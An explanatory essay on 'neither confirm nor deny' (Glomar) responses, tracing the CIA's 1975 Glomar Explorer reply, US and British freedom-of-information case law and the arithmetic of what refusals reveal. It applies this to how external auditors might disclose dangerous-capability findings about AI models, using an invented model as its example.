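# Neither confirming nor denying: hiding whether a hazard has been found

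## How the existence of a record can be the secret

Someone who gives a neither-confirm-nor-deny response refuses to say whether the thing they were asked about exists. The best-known users of this response are government agencies, which give it to people who request official records. When a US agency gives it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the 1966 law that lets the public request federal records, lawyers call it a Glomar response, after a ship. Britain's freedom-of-information law has its own version. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities could respond the same way about what they find, but whether they should is an open question.

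The phrase "neither confirm nor deny" is older than the Freedom of Information Act. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), an explainer from the US office that mediates disputes over records requests, traces it at least to 1911, when a railroad told the Boston Globe that it would neither confirm nor deny reports about its plans. Unlike a railroad, which has no duty to answer a newspaper, a federal agency must answer a records request and release the record unless one of nine exemptions applies. The exemptions protect interests such as national security and personal privacy.

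Both the content of a record and its existence can be secret. An agency that withholds content in the ordinary way searches for the record, blacks out some or all of it and names the exemption, which confirms that the record exists. This confirmation is usually harmless. But in an example that OGIS uses, someone requests the investigation file of a person whom the public has never connected with a crime. If the agency confirms that it has the file, it ties that person's name to a criminal inquiry, even if it blacks out every page.

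### The Glomar Explorer

In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank northwest of Hawaii, in about three miles of water, with nuclear missiles on board. The Soviet navy searched for the wreck but couldn't find it. The US Navy did, and the CIA set out to raise it in an operation called Project Azorian, hoping to recover the missiles, code books and cipher machines. Engineers planned to lift the wreck with a giant claw, lowered on a string of pipe from a purpose-built ship. A ship that large needed a cover story, so the billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name to the claim that it would mine manganese from the ocean floor. The ship was called the Hughes Glomar Explorer, "Glomar" being short for Global Marine, a company involved in the project.

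*Military Audit Project v. Casey* (1981), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., recounts later press reports that the claw gripped the submarine in the summer of 1974. The submarine broke in two about halfway up, and only the forward third reached the surface. By then the operation had cost $350 million.

The secret came out through a burglary. According to the CIA's *Project Azorian*, thieves broke into a Hughes office in Los Angeles in June 1974, just before the ship sailed, and took a document that linked Hughes to the CIA and the ship. The search for the document drew attention, and in February 1975 the Los Angeles Times printed a first, garbled account. William Colby, the CIA's director, asked editors one by one to hold the story, and briefed them on the project in return. The New York Times, the Washington Post and the three big television networks were among those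 that agreed to wait until someone else published it. The columnist Jack Anderson published it on 18 March.

President Ford met his advisers the next day. Citing the minutes, the National Security Archive (2012), a private group that collects declassified documents, reports that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger wanted to confirm the story and called the salvage a major American accomplishment. Colby disagreed, recalling that a summit in Paris collapsed in 1960 after President Eisenhower took responsibility for the U-2 spy flights over the Soviet Union. He advised against putting the Soviets "under such pressure to respond", according to the minutes (Ford Library, 1975). His view prevailed. Ten days later, the Soviet ambassador delivered a note of complaint that referred only to press reports. In *Soviet Query on Submarine Salvage*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger (1975) warned Ford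 that any official written confirmation would challenge the Soviets, even if they did not react at once.

By this point newspapers had published the story, but the officials still had to avoid admitting it. Moscow could overlook a report by an American columnist much more easily than a statement from the American government.

### What the CIA wrote to Harriet Phillippi

On 21 March 1975 Harriet Phillippi, then Washington correspondent for Rolling Stone, sent the CIA a FOIA request. She asked for all records of the CIA's attempts to persuade the news media to keep quiet about the Glomar Explorer, rather than for records about the submarine. If CIA officials had pleaded with editors over the ship, the CIA presumably had a stake in it. Confirming that such records existed would therefore have been the admission that Colby and Kissinger wanted to avoid, even before Phillippi read any of them.

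The CIA could not truthfully have answered "no." *Controlling Discourse, Foreclosing Recourse*, Wagner's law article on the spread of the Glomar response, describes the agency's task as finding a reply that kept its secrets without lying. A lie was especially risky at the time because the Watergate scandal had just forced a president to resign and Congress had strengthened FOIA in 1974.

In its first letter, dated 4 April, the CIA wrote that "any records that might exist" revealing a CIA connection with the ship would be classified. It added that even their existence or non-existence touched on intelligence sources and methods, which its director had a legal duty to protect. Phillippi appealed within the agency. In a second letter, dated 21 May, the CIA told her that Carl Duckett, its deputy director for science and technology, had decided that US government involvement in the activities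 she asked about "can neither be confirmed nor denied". The CIA said that "the fact of the existence or non-existence" of any material showing a CIA connection was therefore itself a classified secret, and that acknowledging either could compromise intelligence operations and technology and disrupt foreign relations.

The D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976) includes the main passage of the May letter, which a dissenting judge copied into a footnote. In a catchier and better-known version, the CIA can neither confirm nor deny the existence of the information, but "hypothetically, if such data were to exist, the subject matter would be classified". That version comes from a former CIA lawyer who appears under the pseudonym Walt Logan in Radiolab's public-radio episode *Neither Confirm Nor Deny* (2019). He recalled drafting the reply in about half an hour, some four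 decades earlier, and introduced his wording with "basically the following". OGIS prints nearly the same sentence as the CIA's actual reply and cites the 1976 ruling for it, but the word "hypothetically" is not in that ruling.

The letter is the better evidence, since the court had it in the case file. Logan's memory is close in substance, because the April letter already says that any records that might exist would be classified. He may have condensed the two letters, or a draft that has not surfaced. But the real letters give a reason for hiding whether records exist, while his version gives a reason only for hiding what they contain.

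The judges treated the existence or nonexistence of records as the content the CIA was withholding. They wrote that it was as if Phillippi had asked to see a document whose whole text was either "Yes, we have records" or "No, we do not", and the CIA had refused to show it to her.

### Six replies to one question

The appeals court sent the case back in 1976 so that the CIA could first justify its position in public as far as possible. A new administration then changed course, and in May 1977 the government admitted that the CIA had run the project and pressured news organizations. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Phillippi v. Cent. Intelligence Agency* (1981), the CIA then acknowledged 154 documents, releasing 16 in full and 134 with deletions, and withholding 4 entirely. One request had thus drawn four kinds of reply: a refusal to confirm or deny, full release, redaction and acknowledged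 withholding. An agency can also say that it has no records, or not answer at all. These six responses differ in what the asker learns and in whether they can be lies, meaning statements that the speaker knows to be false.

When an agency releases a record in full, the asker learns that the record exists and what is in it. The agency could still lie by forging a page, or by handing over 16 documents and claiming that there are no others.

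From a redacted record, the requester learns that the record exists, part of what it says, and where text was removed. Phillippi could tell that the deletions were in transcripts of Colby's telephone calls with journalists, in CIA accounts of other talks with the press, and in memos between CIA officials. Both the visible text and the stated reason for a deletion can be false.

In an acknowledged withholding, the agency says that it has the record but will not release it. Phillippi learned that four more documents existed, and the legal ground for withholding them, but none of their text. An agency could also make this response falsely, by claiming to hold something that does not exist, and the CIA had a motive to do so. David Sharp, a CIA officer on the salvage mission, told Radiolab that the agency wanted the Soviets to worry about what it had recovered from their missiles. The CIA could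 have announced that it had such information and would not share it, but that would have been a lie because, by the programme's account, it had none.

"No records" is the reply most obviously open to lying, since an agency that has the record need only deny it. The reply can also be honest but wrong, because the agency usually knows only that a search found nothing. The reply is common. For *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the whole federal government for its Glomar letters from fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Nearly 300 agencies and sub-agencies answered with data. Just over a third reported at least one such letter, for a total of more than 5,000, and the rest replied that they had no matching documents or had sent no such letters.

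An agency that will neither confirm nor deny that records exist cannot lie about their existence, because it makes no claim either way. It can still lie about its reason, for instance by claiming that an answer would harm national security when it would only embarrass an official. US law allows the reply if "the fact of the existence or nonexistence" of the records falls within an exemption (D.C. Circuit, 2007). The requester learns that the agency refuses to answer and which exemption it relies on. According to OGIS, the agency ordinarily does not search for the records, so the official who signs the letter may not know whether any exist.

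A person requesting records may already know more than the agency's reply reveals. In 2001 the CIA told Sergio Florez that it would release its records on his father, a Cuban diplomat who had defected, once his father signed a privacy waiver. His father had Alzheimer's disease, and Florez did not pursue the request. He asked again after his father died in 2013, and Wagner reports that the CIA would then neither confirm nor deny that it had any records.

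Silence is the last of the six. The CIA gave the Reporters Committee neither data nor a refusal, and in March 2024 its website still listed the request as in process, with no completion date. An asker cannot tell from silence alone whether anyone has looked. An agency that stays silent asserts nothing, so it does not lie, although it can use silence to mislead. What an asker may reasonably infer from silence or a refusal depends on when the agency uses them.

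### The same question put to an AI auditor

In an AI audit, someone outside the team that built a model (the auditor) tests it or reviews its safety evidence and reports the result. Auditors looking for dangerous abilities may question the model, set it tasks that resemble steps in an attack, or compare how well people do such tasks with and without its help. Experts in the subject then judge the results. A dangerous capability finding is an auditor's conclusion that a model can give material help with serious harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. "Material" is a matter of judgement, but it generally means help that a person could not easily have got from a textbook or a web search. A clean case is an audit that finds no dangerous capability.

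In an invented example, an auditor has examined a model called Tern, and a reporter asks whether the auditor found that Tern gave material help with making a biological weapon. Here, "existence" means whether the auditor made such a finding, and "content" means which steps Tern helped with, how much it helped, and what the testers typed to get the help.

| Reply | What the auditor does | What the reporter learns | Can it be a lie? |
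|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Publishes the finding with all the tests and Tern's answers | That the finding exists, and all its detail | Yes, if the auditor altered results or hid some tests |
| Redaction | Publishes the finding but blacks out the methods and answers | That the finding exists, some detail, and where the gaps are | Yes, in the visible text or in the reason for the gaps |
| Acknowledged withholding | Replies: "We made that finding and will not publish it" | That Tern gave material help, without the detail | Yes, if the auditor made no such finding |
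| "No records" | Replies: "We have no such finding" | That no finding exists, if the reply is true | Yes, if the auditor did make the finding |
| Neither confirm nor deny | Replies: "We will not say whether we made such a finding" | Nothing about the finding from the words alone | Not about the finding, but the stated reason can be false |
| Silence | Does not reply | Nothing from the silence alone | No, though it can mislead |

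The fourth reply, "We have no such finding," needs more care here than with government files. It is true whether the auditor tested Tern for biological risks and found nothing or never ran those tests. Only the first case gives some evidence that Tern lacks dangerous biological abilities, and even then the testers may have failed to draw out an ability it has.

The example also shows that how much a record's existence reveals depends on the question. If the reporter had asked whether the auditor holds any report on Tern, a "yes" would have revealed very little. The question about biological weapons is so specific that a "yes" reveals the audit's main conclusion. The same applies to requests for government records, and OGIS advises anyone who receives a Glomar response to consider a new, broader request, which the agency may be able to answer openly.

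An auditor could also split its answer, as US agencies do when they confirm some records and refuse to confirm or deny others in the same letter. The auditor might then give the reporter full results on Tern's hacking skills but refuse to confirm or deny anything about biology.

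## Refusing to confirm or deny under freedom-of-information law

Courts allow a US agency to give a Glomar response only when confirming or denying that the records exist would itself cause a harm covered by a FOIA exemption. Congress did not write the response into FOIA, and judges derived it from the purposes of the law's nine exemptions, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2013).

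### How a court tests a refusal

When a requester sues, the agency must justify its refusal by linking it to at least one exemption, and an official must explain in an affidavit (a sworn statement) what an answer would reveal. In Harriet Phillippi's case, the D.C. Circuit required a public affidavit "in as much detail as is possible". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Glomar*, a guide for requesters, still lists this as the rule. An agency may add a classified affidavit for the judge alone, but the Department of Justice notes that the judge must first try to create as complete a public record as possible.

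The judge then reviews the refusal afresh, but the standard favours the agency. Its justification is good enough if it appears "logical" or "plausible", and in national-security cases judges must also give "substantial weight" to the affidavit's account of classified matters. So a judge can have doubts about the harm and still uphold the refusal. In 2011 the trial judge in the ACLU's case about drone strikes wrote that the CIA's judgment only had to be reasonable, specific, plausible and made in good faith, even if the court did not wholly agree with it.

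A requester can still win by pointing to evidence that contradicts the affidavit, by showing bad faith, or by proving that the agency has already made the fact public. This is hard for someone who does not know whether any records exist. The ACLU of D.C.'s *Connell v. CIA*, a summary of a later case, describes the Glomar response as "a tempting opportunity for abuse", because it defeats a request before the agency has to explain why the contents of any record are exempt.

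### The national-security version

The CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) usually rely on Exemptions 1 and 3 together. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information. Exemption 3 covers information protected by another statute, such as the National Security Act of 1947, which requires intelligence chiefs to protect their sources and methods. Executive Order 13,526 of 2009, the current presidential order on classification, expressly lets an agency refuse to confirm or deny that records exist when their existence or nonexistence is itself classified.

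The CIA's letters now cite that order. *Pickering v. CIA* (2026), a federal court order, quotes one telling a lawyer that the CIA could "neither confirm nor deny having such records" insofar as they would reveal a "classified association" with the lawyer's client. This wording is narrower than the CIA's 1975 reply to Phillippi, and leaves the agency free to search for and release records of any link it has already admitted.

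Millett (2025), writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Project for Privacy and Surveillance Accountability, Inc. v. DOJ*, explained why either a "yes" or a "no" can do damage. The Project, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on surveillance, had asked six agencies for records on the "upstreaming" and "unmasking" of 48 current and former members of Congress's intelligence committees, including Marco Rubio and Kamala Harris. In upstream collection, an agency takes a foreign target's communications from the internet's backbone, with the compelled help of the companies that run it, and can also pick up Americans' communications. Agencies normally mask those Americans' names in their reports, and unmasking reveals a name to an official who needs it. An answer could therefore have shown whether the agencies had collected the communications of the legislators who oversee them.

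All six agencies refused to confirm or deny. According to their affidavits, a "yes" could warn people in contact with those legislators that someone was monitoring them. A "no" could reveal to the same people that they were not being watched, exposing a gap in surveillance. The NSA also explained why it could not refuse only for the sensitive names. If it said that it had nothing on Persons A and B but declined to answer about Person C, anyone comparing the replies would conclude that C had turned up in its surveillance and that A and B could talk safely. The agency therefore has to give the same refusal for all three. Under this practice, called consistent use, an agency refuses whether or not it has something to hide, so that the refusal carries no information.

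The court upheld all six refusals. The Project had argued that the agencies should at least have searched their files, since they might have found something harmless to release. Millett replied that FOIA does not require a search whose result the agency could never report. The Project also suggested that its request covered policy papers, such as a hypothetical guide to unmasking members of Congress. Millett read the request as limited to the 48 people it named, so the agencies did not have to consider general papers.

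The Project objected that nobody had marked anything as classified, though the executive order requires officials to mark classified documents. Millett answered for the court that there was nothing to mark, because the classified fact was an official's judgment that any answer would do harm. The order covers knowledge as well as documents, so an agency can classify the answer to a question even if it has no documents on the subject.

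### The privacy version

Agencies also use the Glomar response to protect people's reputations, as in OGIS's example of the investigation file. The Department of Justice's guidance note to agencies, *Privacy "Glomarization"* (1986), uses an example of ten requests about ten named people to show why the response must be used consistently. If an agency answers "no records" to nine of the requests and refuses to confirm or deny the tenth, it discloses that the tenth person has a file.

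The privacy interest no longer applies if the person has died, has waived privacy in writing, or is already publicly known as a subject of investigation because the government has confirmed it, usually by prosecuting. Otherwise the agency has to weigh the person's privacy against the public interest in disclosure. When an agency refuses on national-security grounds instead, the court asks whether the claimed harm is plausible and does not weigh it against what the public would gain.

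In practice, the weighing still protects many powerful people. The 1986 note cites a court that let the Justice Department refuse to confirm or deny investigations of North Carolina's governor, lieutenant governor and attorney general. The note treats formal findings of misconduct by senior officials differently, because the public has a strong interest in them.

The Department of Justice has since relaxed one safeguard. In 1986 it told agencies to search for the file and read it before refusing, to check whether the person had died, whether the government had confirmed the investigation, and whether the public interest outweighed privacy. In later training slides, *Advanced Considerations Exemptions 6 & 7(C)*, it tells staff that they can generally refuse without a search. This saves work and avoids accidental hints, but an official who has not read the file cannot know whether it contains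 something the public has a strong interest in seeing.

In one exercise in the slides, news reports speculate that the FBI is investigating a man called John Smith, and someone requests his file. The FBI can still refuse to confirm or deny that the file exists, because speculation does not end Smith's privacy interest. Smith then tells a local news programme that the FBI did investigate him, and insists that he is innocent. There is no longer any reason to hide the file's existence, so the FBI moves to a "categorical denial", which admits that there are records but withholds their contents as a class.

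### Who refuses, and on what grounds

The Reporters Committee counted more than 5,000 Glomar letters, with the total steady at about 1,000 a year. The NSA sent over 2,700 of them, followed by the Air Force's Office of Special Investigations with 608 and the US Marshals Service with 282. The Department of Veterans Affairs sent 202.

Many letters cited more than one exemption, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

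| Exemption | What it covers | Share of all reported letters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information | 51.7% |
| 3 | Information that another statute protects | 55.8% |
| 6 | Personal privacy | 31.8% |
| 7 | Law-enforcement records, including private details in them | 38.2% |

The NSA's letters alone make the national-security version look dominant here. They cited only Exemptions 1 and 3, typically both. Of the remaining letters, 79.2% cited Exemption 7 and 65.8% cited Exemption 6. Outside the NSA, the typical reported refusal protected a named person in an investigator's files.

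That picture might be different if the missing agencies had supplied data. The CIA supplied none. The FBI rejected the request, saying it would have to conduct research and answer questions. The Drug Enforcement Administration, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, and Customs and Border Protection also refused, and the State Department had yet to answer. Several of these agencies are known for Glomar responses, so 5,000 is a minimum, and the true share of national-security refusals could be higher or lower than the table suggests. Official statistics do not fill the gap, because agencies generally leave Glomar responses out of their yearly FOIA reports. A federal advisory committee tried to survey agencies in 2022 but got only a few replies.

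### Official acknowledgment

An agency loses the right to a Glomar response once it has officially acknowledged that the records exist. To show this, the requester must point to an earlier official, documented public disclosure that matches the information now sought and is as specific. The disclosure only has to reveal that the records exist, since their existence is what the refusal protects.

In *Wolf v. CIA* (2007), the CIA refused to say whether it had records on Jorge Eliécer Gaitán, a Colombian politician who was assassinated. But a CIA director had read parts of the agency's dispatches about the killing aloud to Congress. The D.C. Circuit held that the CIA had to admit to having those dispatches, but could still refuse to say whether it had any others.

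The ACLU's case about drones was less straightforward. In January 2010 the ACLU asked the CIA for records on targeted killings by drone, whether by the CIA or the armed forces. The CIA refused to confirm or deny, because an answer would show whether it was involved in drone strikes or at least had an "intelligence interest" in them. By the time of the appeal, President Obama had described the strikes in an online forum, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had given a speech about how the government chose its targets. Leon Panetta, as CIA director, had publicly called the operations in Pakistan very precise and "the only game in town". None of these officials had said that the CIA flew the drones or had documents about them.

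The D.C. Circuit nevertheless rejected the refusal in March 2013. Because the ACLU had not limited its request to CIA drones, confirming that records existed would have revealed only that the CIA was interested in American drone strikes. After those statements, nobody could seriously doubt that an intelligence agency had such an interest. Its director also could not have vouched for the strikes' precision if the agency had no documents about them. The judges said that the CIA was asking them to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

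The ACLU had won an admission that some records existed, but not the records themselves. The case went back to the trial court to settle how much the CIA had to say about them. An agency usually files a *Vaughn* index, a list that describes the withheld documents and gives an exemption for each. The CIA preferred a "no number, no list" response, in which an agency admits that it has records but does not give their number, dates or type. The appeals court left open whether the CIA could do this, but said that such a response would need unusual circumstances and a particularly persuasive affidavit.

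Requesters have since tried to extend the drone ruling, without much success. On 19 July 2017 the Washington Post reported that President Trump had ended a secret CIA programme to arm and train Syrian rebels. On 24 July Trump tweeted that the Post had "fabricated the facts on my ending massive, dangerous, and wasteful payments to Syrian rebels". The New York Times asked the CIA for its records on the programme Trump had tweeted about, and the CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

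The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, upheld the refusal by two votes to one. Walker (2020), in *The New York Times v. Central Intelligence Agency*, accepted that Trump might have been admitting to the payments and calling them wasteful, but might also have been repeating what he took to be the Post's inventions. Neither Trump's tweet nor his interview the next day mentioned the CIA. That left "lingering doubts" about whether there was a programme and whether the CIA had an interest in it, and an official answer would have removed them. Walker wrote that the drone statements had been far more precise and numerous.

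The Times also argued that Trump had declassified the programme by talking about it. Walker rejected this too, because even a president has to follow set procedures to declassify information, and the Times cited no authority showing that a president can do so by accident.

Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented. He thought the tweet could plausibly mean only that the government had made some payments to Syrian rebels. He also thought the majority had overlooked how little was at stake, since the CIA would only have had to say whether it had records and could still have defended withholding all their contents. A trial judge in Washington had read the tweet the same way, but the D.C. Circuit overturned that ruling in 2021. Which side is right depends on how much doubt justifies a refusal. Katzmann has the better case if the question is which reading is more natural, but under the majority's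 strict test the CIA wins as long as a second reading is possible.

Walker took the phrase "lingering doubts" from an earlier case that shows how far courts will go to preserve such doubts. Valerie Plame Wilson, a former CIA officer, wanted to publish the dates of her service before 2002. The CIA's personnel department had listed the dates in a letter to her, and a member of Congress had printed the letter in the Congressional Record. The Second Circuit still held in 2009 that the CIA had not officially disclosed the dates. The judges reasoned that anything short of a formal disclosure leaves readers some room to doubt the information, and that this uncertainty has value. In 1975 Colby and Kissinger had worried instead that an official admission would force Moscow to react.

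The source of a statement matters as much as its clarity. In *James Connell, III v. CIA*, Garcia (2024) considered a Senate committee's report on the CIA's detention programme. The report's published summary said that 14 detainees who moved to Guantánamo Bay in September 2006 "remained under the operational control of the CIA". James Connell, a lawyer for one of them, asked the CIA for records of its operational control over Camp 7, a part of the base. The CIA searched only records it had already released or cleared for possible release. It found three documents, released two with redactions and withheld the third. It would neither confirm nor deny having records that showed any classified connection.

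Connell made two arguments, and the D.C. Circuit rejected both. He first argued that the Senate summary was an official acknowledgment, since the CIA had commented on a draft and taken part in the declassification review. Garcia answered that only the agency, or a parent body such as the president, can acknowledge something on its behalf. Congress cannot, however credible its report, and neither can the FBI, the State Department or the government's personnel office. The court had applied the same rule in 2021 in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA*, where the requester wanted to know whether four intelligence agencies had been aware of a threat to the journalist Jamal Khashoggi before his murder. Of the two documents that the CIA had released to Connell, one placed the detainees under the exclusive control of the Department of Defense.

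Connell also argued that courts should still consider outside evidence when deciding whether a refusal is plausible. If everyone can see that the CIA ran Camp 7, he reasoned, the agency would reveal nothing by admitting that it has some records. Garcia called this an "end-run" around the rule on official acknowledgment, because it would let a requester use statements by other bodies to prove indirectly what those statements could not prove directly. Garcia considered the drone case different because the public statements there came from the CIA's own director and the White House.

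A US court can therefore uphold a refusal about something that nearly everyone believes, if the agency and the president have kept quiet about it. The reasoning has some force, because a foreign intelligence service that reads a Senate report has to allow for mistakes in it. But a more reliable outside source leaves less doubt for the refusal to protect, and under *Connell* a judge is not allowed to assess how much doubt remains.

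The Second Circuit has been more willing to look at outside evidence. While Sergio Florez was appealing the CIA's refusal, the FBI released several documents about his father. The Second Circuit called them relevant and in 2016 sent the case back to the trial judge to consider them. Garcia found that decision unpersuasive. In its petition on Connell's behalf, *Connell v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2024), the ACLU of D.C. asked the Supreme Court to settle which evidence a judge may weigh.

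The two courts have also described the standard differently. The Second Circuit has written that a Glomar response requires unusual circumstances and a particularly persuasive affidavit. In a separate opinion in *Connell*, Judge Douglas Ginsburg objected that the Second Circuit had taken this language from the D.C. Circuit's drone ruling, where it referred to "no number, no list" responses. If Ginsburg is right, the D.C. Circuit demands more of an agency that admits to having records but will not describe them than of one that will not say whether it has any.

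In the 2025 ruling on members of Congress, Millett took a similarly narrow view of past disclosures. In 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had released a redacted list of officials who asked to unmask Michael Flynn, a former national security adviser. The Project argued that this release showed agencies could discuss unmasking without causing harm. Millett replied that an agency that has disclosed some information on a subject can still withhold other information on it.

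### Exclusions: answering as if the records did not exist

In 1986 Congress decided that for some law-enforcement records even a Glomar response, which names an exemption, would reveal too much. It created three exclusions that let an agency treat certain records as if FOIA did not apply to them and answer the request as though they did not exist.

One exclusion covers a criminal investigation for as long as its subject does not know about it and disclosure could interfere with the case. Another covers informants' files that a third party requests by name, unless the government has officially confirmed that the person is an informant. The last covers FBI records on foreign intelligence, counterintelligence and international terrorism, if their existence is classified.

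The Department of Justice's guide to the exclusions describes how a criminal gang might use FOIA to find an informant if the exclusions did not exist. The gang's leaders make every member sign a privacy waiver, then request each member's file. The waivers prevent the agency from giving a Glomar response on privacy grounds. If the agency cites the exemption for confidential sources in response to one of the requests, it reveals that the member is an informant.

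The exclusion for secret investigations lets an agency hide an investigation without sending a Glomar response to everyone. A person who suspects that the FBI is investigating them can ask for their own file. If the FBI used a Glomar response to hide the answer, it would have to send one to everybody who asks for their own file, nearly all of whom are under no investigation. With the exclusion, it can give most people a normal answer and still keep the secret from the few who are under investigation. As a result, a "no records" reply from a law-enforcement agency no longer shows that there are no records.

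Since 2012 the Justice Department has required agencies with criminal law-enforcement records to put a standard notice in every FOIA reply, whether or not they have used an exclusion. The notice says that Congress excluded three categories of records, that the reply covers only records subject to FOIA, and that the recipient should not take the notice as a sign that excluded records do or do not exist. With this notice, the reply is literally true even if the agency holds excluded records. Agencies also report each year how many times they have used exclusions, so the public can learn the total but not which requests were involved.

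The government follows the same practice in court. Whenever a plaintiff alleges that an agency used an exclusion, the government files a private declaration with the judge, either defending the exclusion or stating that there was none. The judge then normally rules in public that if the agency used an exclusion, it "was, and remains, amply justified". In 2017, however, one trial judge stated openly that the Secret Service had not invoked the exclusion for secret investigations. If judges did this in every case where no exclusion was used, the standard wording would reveal that one had been used in the remaining cases.

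#### When the FBI misled a judge

In May 2006 six Muslim organisations and five individuals in southern California asked the FBI for any records of its surveillance of them. Almost a year later the FBI told nine of the eleven that it had found no responsive records. It found one document each for the other two and released four pages in all. After the group sued, the FBI produced about 120 more pages for members of the nine. It had removed long passages that it described as "outside the scope" of the request.

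The government assured the court that it had handed over every passage that mentioned the plaintiffs. The judge, Cormac Carney, doubted that so much could fall outside such a broad request, and ordered the FBI to show him the full pages in private. In May 2009 an FBI official stated for the first time that the bureau had withheld information covered by the request and had found many more documents than it had disclosed. Carney (2011), in *Islamic Shura Council v. Federal Bureau of Investigation*, called the government's earlier statements "blatantly false".

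Government lawyers argued that FOIA allowed them to give the court the same misinformation they gave the requesters, because the truth would endanger national security. Carney found no support for this in the exemptions or exclusions. An agency may keep some facts from a requester, but a judge who does not know those facts cannot check whether the agency has followed the law. He added that the government could have told him the truth in a private filing without risking security. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed in *Islamic Shura Council v. FBI* (Schroeder, 2011) that FOIA does not let an agency withhold information from a court, and described Carney as "justifiably annoyed".

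The requesters gained little from this. Carney had read the hidden documents and concluded that the FBI could lawfully withhold them. But his public order confirmed that the FBI had found more records on the plaintiffs, a fact it had tried to conceal.

In November 2011 Carney ordered the government to pay a financial penalty. According to the Central District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2011), the government said that it had not meant to mislead anyone. It claimed to have followed the attorney general's established policy of denying that responsive documents existed if disclosure would compromise national security. The Ninth Circuit reversed the penalty in 2014 because a court cannot impose this kind of penalty if it had already decided the underlying dispute when the motion was filed, according to Willamette Law Online's *Islamic Shura Council of So.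 Cal. v. FBI* (2014). The requesters could hardly have moved sooner, since they had not known about the false statements. The 2011 ruling that an agency may not deceive a court remained in place.

### Britain's duty to confirm or deny

Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 explicitly provides for the neither-confirm-nor-deny response. The Act gives a requester two separate rights: to be told whether a public authority holds the information, and to receive it. Section 1(1)(a) creates the first right. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator that hears complaints about refusals, calls the corresponding obligation "the duty to confirm or deny" in its *Part two*. An authority can refuse to confirm or deny if doing so would in itself disclose exempt information or harm the interest that an exemption protects.

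The law has separate exemptions for disclosing information and for confirming whether it exists. Section 43, for example, protects commercial interests. One provision covers information whose disclosure would harm those interests, and another covers cases where just confirming or denying that the information exists would harm them. An authority that relies on the second provision has to justify its refusal to confirm or deny separately from any refusal to disclose the information.

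Most exemptions also require a public-interest test under section 2 of the Act. An authority can refuse to say whether it holds the information only if the public interest in silence outweighs the public interest in answering. American courts do not weigh the public interest when they review national-security refusals. The most important exception to the British test concerns MI5, MI6 and other security bodies. The Act does not cover these bodies, and other authorities can refuse to say whether they hold information from or about them without weighing the public interest. A police force or ministry can also cite the separate national-security exemption, which does require the test. The ICO's *How sections 23 and 24 interact* confirms that an authority may rely on both provisions at once.

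The Commissioner does order authorities to say whether they hold information. In *Royal Holloway University of London (Education)* (2020), someone asked the university about its planning for a no-deal Brexit. The university cited commercial interests and would not say whether it held any information. The Commissioner decided that it was not entitled to refuse and ordered it to confirm or deny.

In another dispute, the campaign group Privacy International (2018) asked police forces for records about IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a phone mast to identify and track nearby mobile phones. The forces refused to confirm or deny holding any. The Commissioner rejected the refusals for legislation, codes of practice and marketing material, but accepted them for internal policy guidance, contracts and other purchase records. This distinction makes sense if the secret is whether a particular force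 owns the device. A force could have a copy of a law or a sales brochure without owning one, but confirming or denying that it held a purchase contract would reveal whether it did.

A requester or an authority that disagrees with the Commissioner can appeal to a tribunal. The Solicitors Journal's *Williams v Information Commissioner* reports one such case. Edward Williams had asked the Home Office for its three latest invoices for taxis carrying asylum seekers to and from a certain hotel. Saying that it held any would have confirmed that asylum seekers were living there. The tribunal upheld the Home Office's refusal because disclosure would probably have endangered vulnerable people.

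A different panel was stricter with a hospital trust in Bolton, which would not say whether it held reviews of its own management, including one by the accountancy firm PwC that a trade journal had already written about. The Commissioner sided with the trust, but the tribunal overturned that decision, according to *NCND for personal data*, a post on the legal blog Information Rights and Wrongs.

According to the ICO's *When to refuse to confirm or deny holding information*, British authorities can sometimes refuse even when unconfirmed information, such as a press report, is already public. The American rule on official acknowledgment is similar. In both countries, a press report counts for less against a refusal than confirmation by the body concerned.

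The Jersey Office of the Information Commissioner's *When to refuse to confirm or deny* advises authorities under the island's freedom-of-information law to give the same refusal every time someone requests a certain type of information, whether or not they hold it. It adds that very specific requests are more likely than general ones to call for a refusal, and that officials need to word the refusal carefully so that it does not reveal whether they hold the information.

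## What readers can infer from a refusal

Some officials give the same refusal every time because people compare replies. How much someone can infer from one refusal depends mainly on how often the same body refuses when it has nothing to hide. The arithmetic is the same for a records office and an AI auditor, so this section reuses the example of Tern, the invented model.

### How often clean cases get a refusal

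Suppose an auditor examines 100 models and finds a dangerous capability in 10 of them. Whenever it finds one, it refuses to confirm or deny it. A reader who knows only these figures, and that Tern is one of the 100 models, should start with a 10% chance that the auditor found a dangerous capability in Tern.

If the auditor announces all 90 clean results, only the 10 models with findings get a refusal, so readers who see a refusal about Tern can be certain that it has a finding. The same flaw appears in the Justice Department's example of an agency that answers "no records" nine times and refuses once. But if the auditor also refuses in half of the clean cases, 55 models get a refusal. Ten of those have findings, so the chance that Tern has one is 18.2%.

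To put this generally, let p be the share of audits with a dangerous finding, and q the share of clean cases that get a refusal anyway. Out of all audits, a share p gets a refusal because there is a finding, and a share (1 − p)q gets one although there is none. A reader who sees a refusal knows only that the model belongs to one of these groups. So:

chance of a finding, given a refusal = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

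This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. With p at 10%, it gives these results for 100 audited models:

| Share of clean cases refused (q) | Models that get a refusal | Clean models left without clearance | Chance of a finding, given a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.444 | 50 | 40 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 18.2% |
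| 1 | 100 | 90 | 10% |

Clearance here means a public statement that the auditor found no dangerous capability. The third column shows how concealment disadvantages the developers of clean models.

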